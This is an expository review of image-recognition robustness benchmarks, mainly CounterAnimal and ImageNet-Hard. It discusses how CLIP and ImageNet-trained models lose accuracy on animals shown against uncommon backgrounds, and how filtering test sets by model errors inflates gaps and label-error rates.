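Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to look for shortcuts that CLIP learns from web data. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 iNaturalist photographs for each of many animal classes, removed unclear ones, and sorted the rest by background, such as snow, water or grass. They then tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 on them, which had been trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. If accuracy on a class varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the backgrounds where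 accuracy was highest and lowest. This left 7,174 photographs with common backgrounds and 5,926 with uncommon ones, in 45 classes.

The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognized 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

Unlike ImageNet-A, CounterAnimal keeps whole groups of photographs, including those the model got right. Most of its photographs therefore aren't natural adversarial images, but the scores are closer to a model's ordinary error rate.

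Over the whole collection, the model used for the selection was 30.2 points less accurate on uncommon backgrounds than on common ones. This gap exaggerates its weakness, because choosing the best and worst group for one model also picks up chance differences. Two other versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on different data, had gaps of 23.5 and 24.2 points. The table shows models that were not used for the selection. Its last column is the odds of a correct answer on common backgrounds divided by the odds on uncommon ones, calculated from the two accuracies.

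| Model | Training data | Common background | Uncommon background | Gap | Factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
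| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1K | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.9 |

#### What makes the gap smaller?

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust, and that better data helps more than additional data. For a ViT-B/16, switching the training data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which is about five times as large, reduced the gap only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. For a ViT-L/14, switching from LAION-2B to DataComp-1B, a smaller but more strictly filtered collection, reduced it from 16.0 to 9.4. Raising the input resolution from the standard size to 336 pixels also helped a little, reducing the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 15.1 to 13.2 points.

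The improvement looks smaller when measured in odds. Between the smallest and largest LAION-2B models in the table, the gap almost halves, but the odds factor falls only from 2.4 to 2.1. Most of the improvement seems to come from recognizing animals better, so that a misleading background changes fewer answers, as in the experiments with pasted backgrounds. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, which adjusts for ordinary accuracy in a different way.

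#### Is CLIP worse than a network trained on ImageNet?

The networks trained on ImageNet had smaller gaps than CLIP models with similar accuracy on common backgrounds. For example, ConvNeXt-L and the CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B both got about 89% of the photographs with common backgrounds right, but ConvNeXt-L's gap was 7.7 points and the CLIP model's was 9.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models don't always generalize better than ImageNet models.

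This conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that CLIP relies more on background in general. CounterAnimal uses backgrounds that a CLIP model handled poorly, just as ImageNet-A uses photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so each collection is harder for models that resemble the one used to build it. *From What to How* found the opposite ranking on another test, with CLIP more robust than linear classifiers. That test used misleading pictures that included 50 of the spurious features Neuhaus and colleagues had found with an ImageNet network.

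A comparison would be fairer if the backgrounds were chosen without looking at any model's mistakes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a benchmark built this way, which shows each of 33 ImageNet classes on the same set of backgrounds.

Wang and colleagues also tested two models that answer questions about pictures, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, giving them 20 possible labels per photograph. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7% on uncommon backgrounds, and LLaVA-1.5's from 40.1% to 30.1%. Both models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how 2026 multimodal models would do.

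#### Are the uncommon photographs simply harder?

The background may not cause the whole gap, because the animals look different too. For example, a flying vulture has its wings spread, while branches may hide part of a vulture perched in a tree.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the backgrounds. A segmentation model divided each photograph into separate objects and background. A program then put each piece on plain gray, enlarged it to fill the input, and had CLIP label it. To identify the animal, the program selected the piece that five CLIP models labeled with the highest average confidence.

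Removing the background reduced CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy gap between common and uncommon backgrounds from 15.0 to 8.8 points. Using the correct label to choose which piece of the image to keep reduced it only slightly further, to 8.5. More than half of the gap remained, so Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that background may not be the main reason the photographs with uncommon backgrounds are harder.

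The part of the gap that disappeared, about 6 points, isn't a clean measure of the background's effect either. The program also enlarged the animal, which can help by itself, and a general rise in accuracy makes a gap smaller. AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP, takes the object's outline as an extra input, but the background stays in the image. With the outline, its gap fell from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but accuracy rose on both groups and the factor in the odds hardly changed (2.3 before and 2.4 after).

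### Does CLIP need some background?

Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in on the center of ImageNet-A photographs raised the accuracy of every ImageNet-trained network they tested, but not that of CLIP. They suggest that CLIP does best at a scale that leaves enough background to recognize the object, and cite evidence that it struggles with tightly cropped objects.

CLIP can nevertheless label almost every photograph in ImageNet-A correctly with the right crop. At least one of the 36 most useful crops led to the right answer for 97.2% of the photographs, compared with 68.4% for ViT-B/32 and about 17% for random guessing. As before, CLIP's figure is an upper limit.

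The results of Rubinstein and colleagues also show that removing the background can lower accuracy. On ImageNet-9 pictures with random backgrounds, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 91.9%. Removing the background raised this to 95.2% when the program used the correct label to find the object, but lowered it to 88.6% when the program used confidence instead. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.8% without the label and to 96.0% with it. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore finding the part of the picture that the label refers to.

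### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues thought that ImageNet-A no longer challenged models like CLIP once the framing was right, so they built a harder collection, ImageNet-Hard. They searched seven existing test sets, including ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, and sets of sketches and artificially corrupted photographs. They kept a picture only if CLIP ViT-L/14 got it wrong in all 324 crops of it. After people checked doubtful labels, 10,980 pictures remained.

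| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-Hard in 2023 |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel inputs | 2.0% |
| AlexNet | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 14.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 15.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | 18.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2, 800-pixel inputs | 39.0% |

The filter affects these scores, as it did on ImageNet-A. OpenAI's two CLIP models did worse than AlexNet, a 2012 network, although they are far more accurate on other collections. None of the 68 OpenCLIP models, which are public versions of CLIP, reached 16%. EfficientNet-L2 had the best score, but it is also larger than the EfficientNets that scored 16.6% and 23.2%, so resolution may not explain its lead.

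ImageNet-Hard provides little evidence about misleading backgrounds. It was designed to contain images that stay difficult even when the object is well framed, and many of them are drawings or corrupted photographs. CLIP correctly labeled 98.45% of the photographs in ImageNet-A in at least one crop, leaving at most about 116 that could be included in ImageNet-Hard.

#### Hard pictures and wrong labels

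Filtering with a better model also produces a set with a larger share of wrong labels. Suppose 2% of photographs have the wrong label, and all of these count as failures for the model. If the model also misclassifies 10% of the correctly labeled photographs, wrong labels make up about 17% of its failures. If it misclassifies only 2% of them, wrong labels make up about half.

Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard are still wrong or doubtful after they removed more than 2,900 pictures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds more generally that choosing pictures that models get wrong raises the share of label errors in a benchmark.

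Such errors are hard to remove automatically. In that study, commercial AI models acting as judges found 65% of the label errors that a human annotator had marked in the other parts of ImageNet-Hard, but only 7% of those in the ImageNet-A part. The annotator also made mistakes, with 86% accuracy on pictures whose correct answer was known, and marked 28% of the pictures as unclear. The judges may therefore have missed real errors in the ImageNet-A part, or the annotator may have rejected correct labels because the photographs were difficult.
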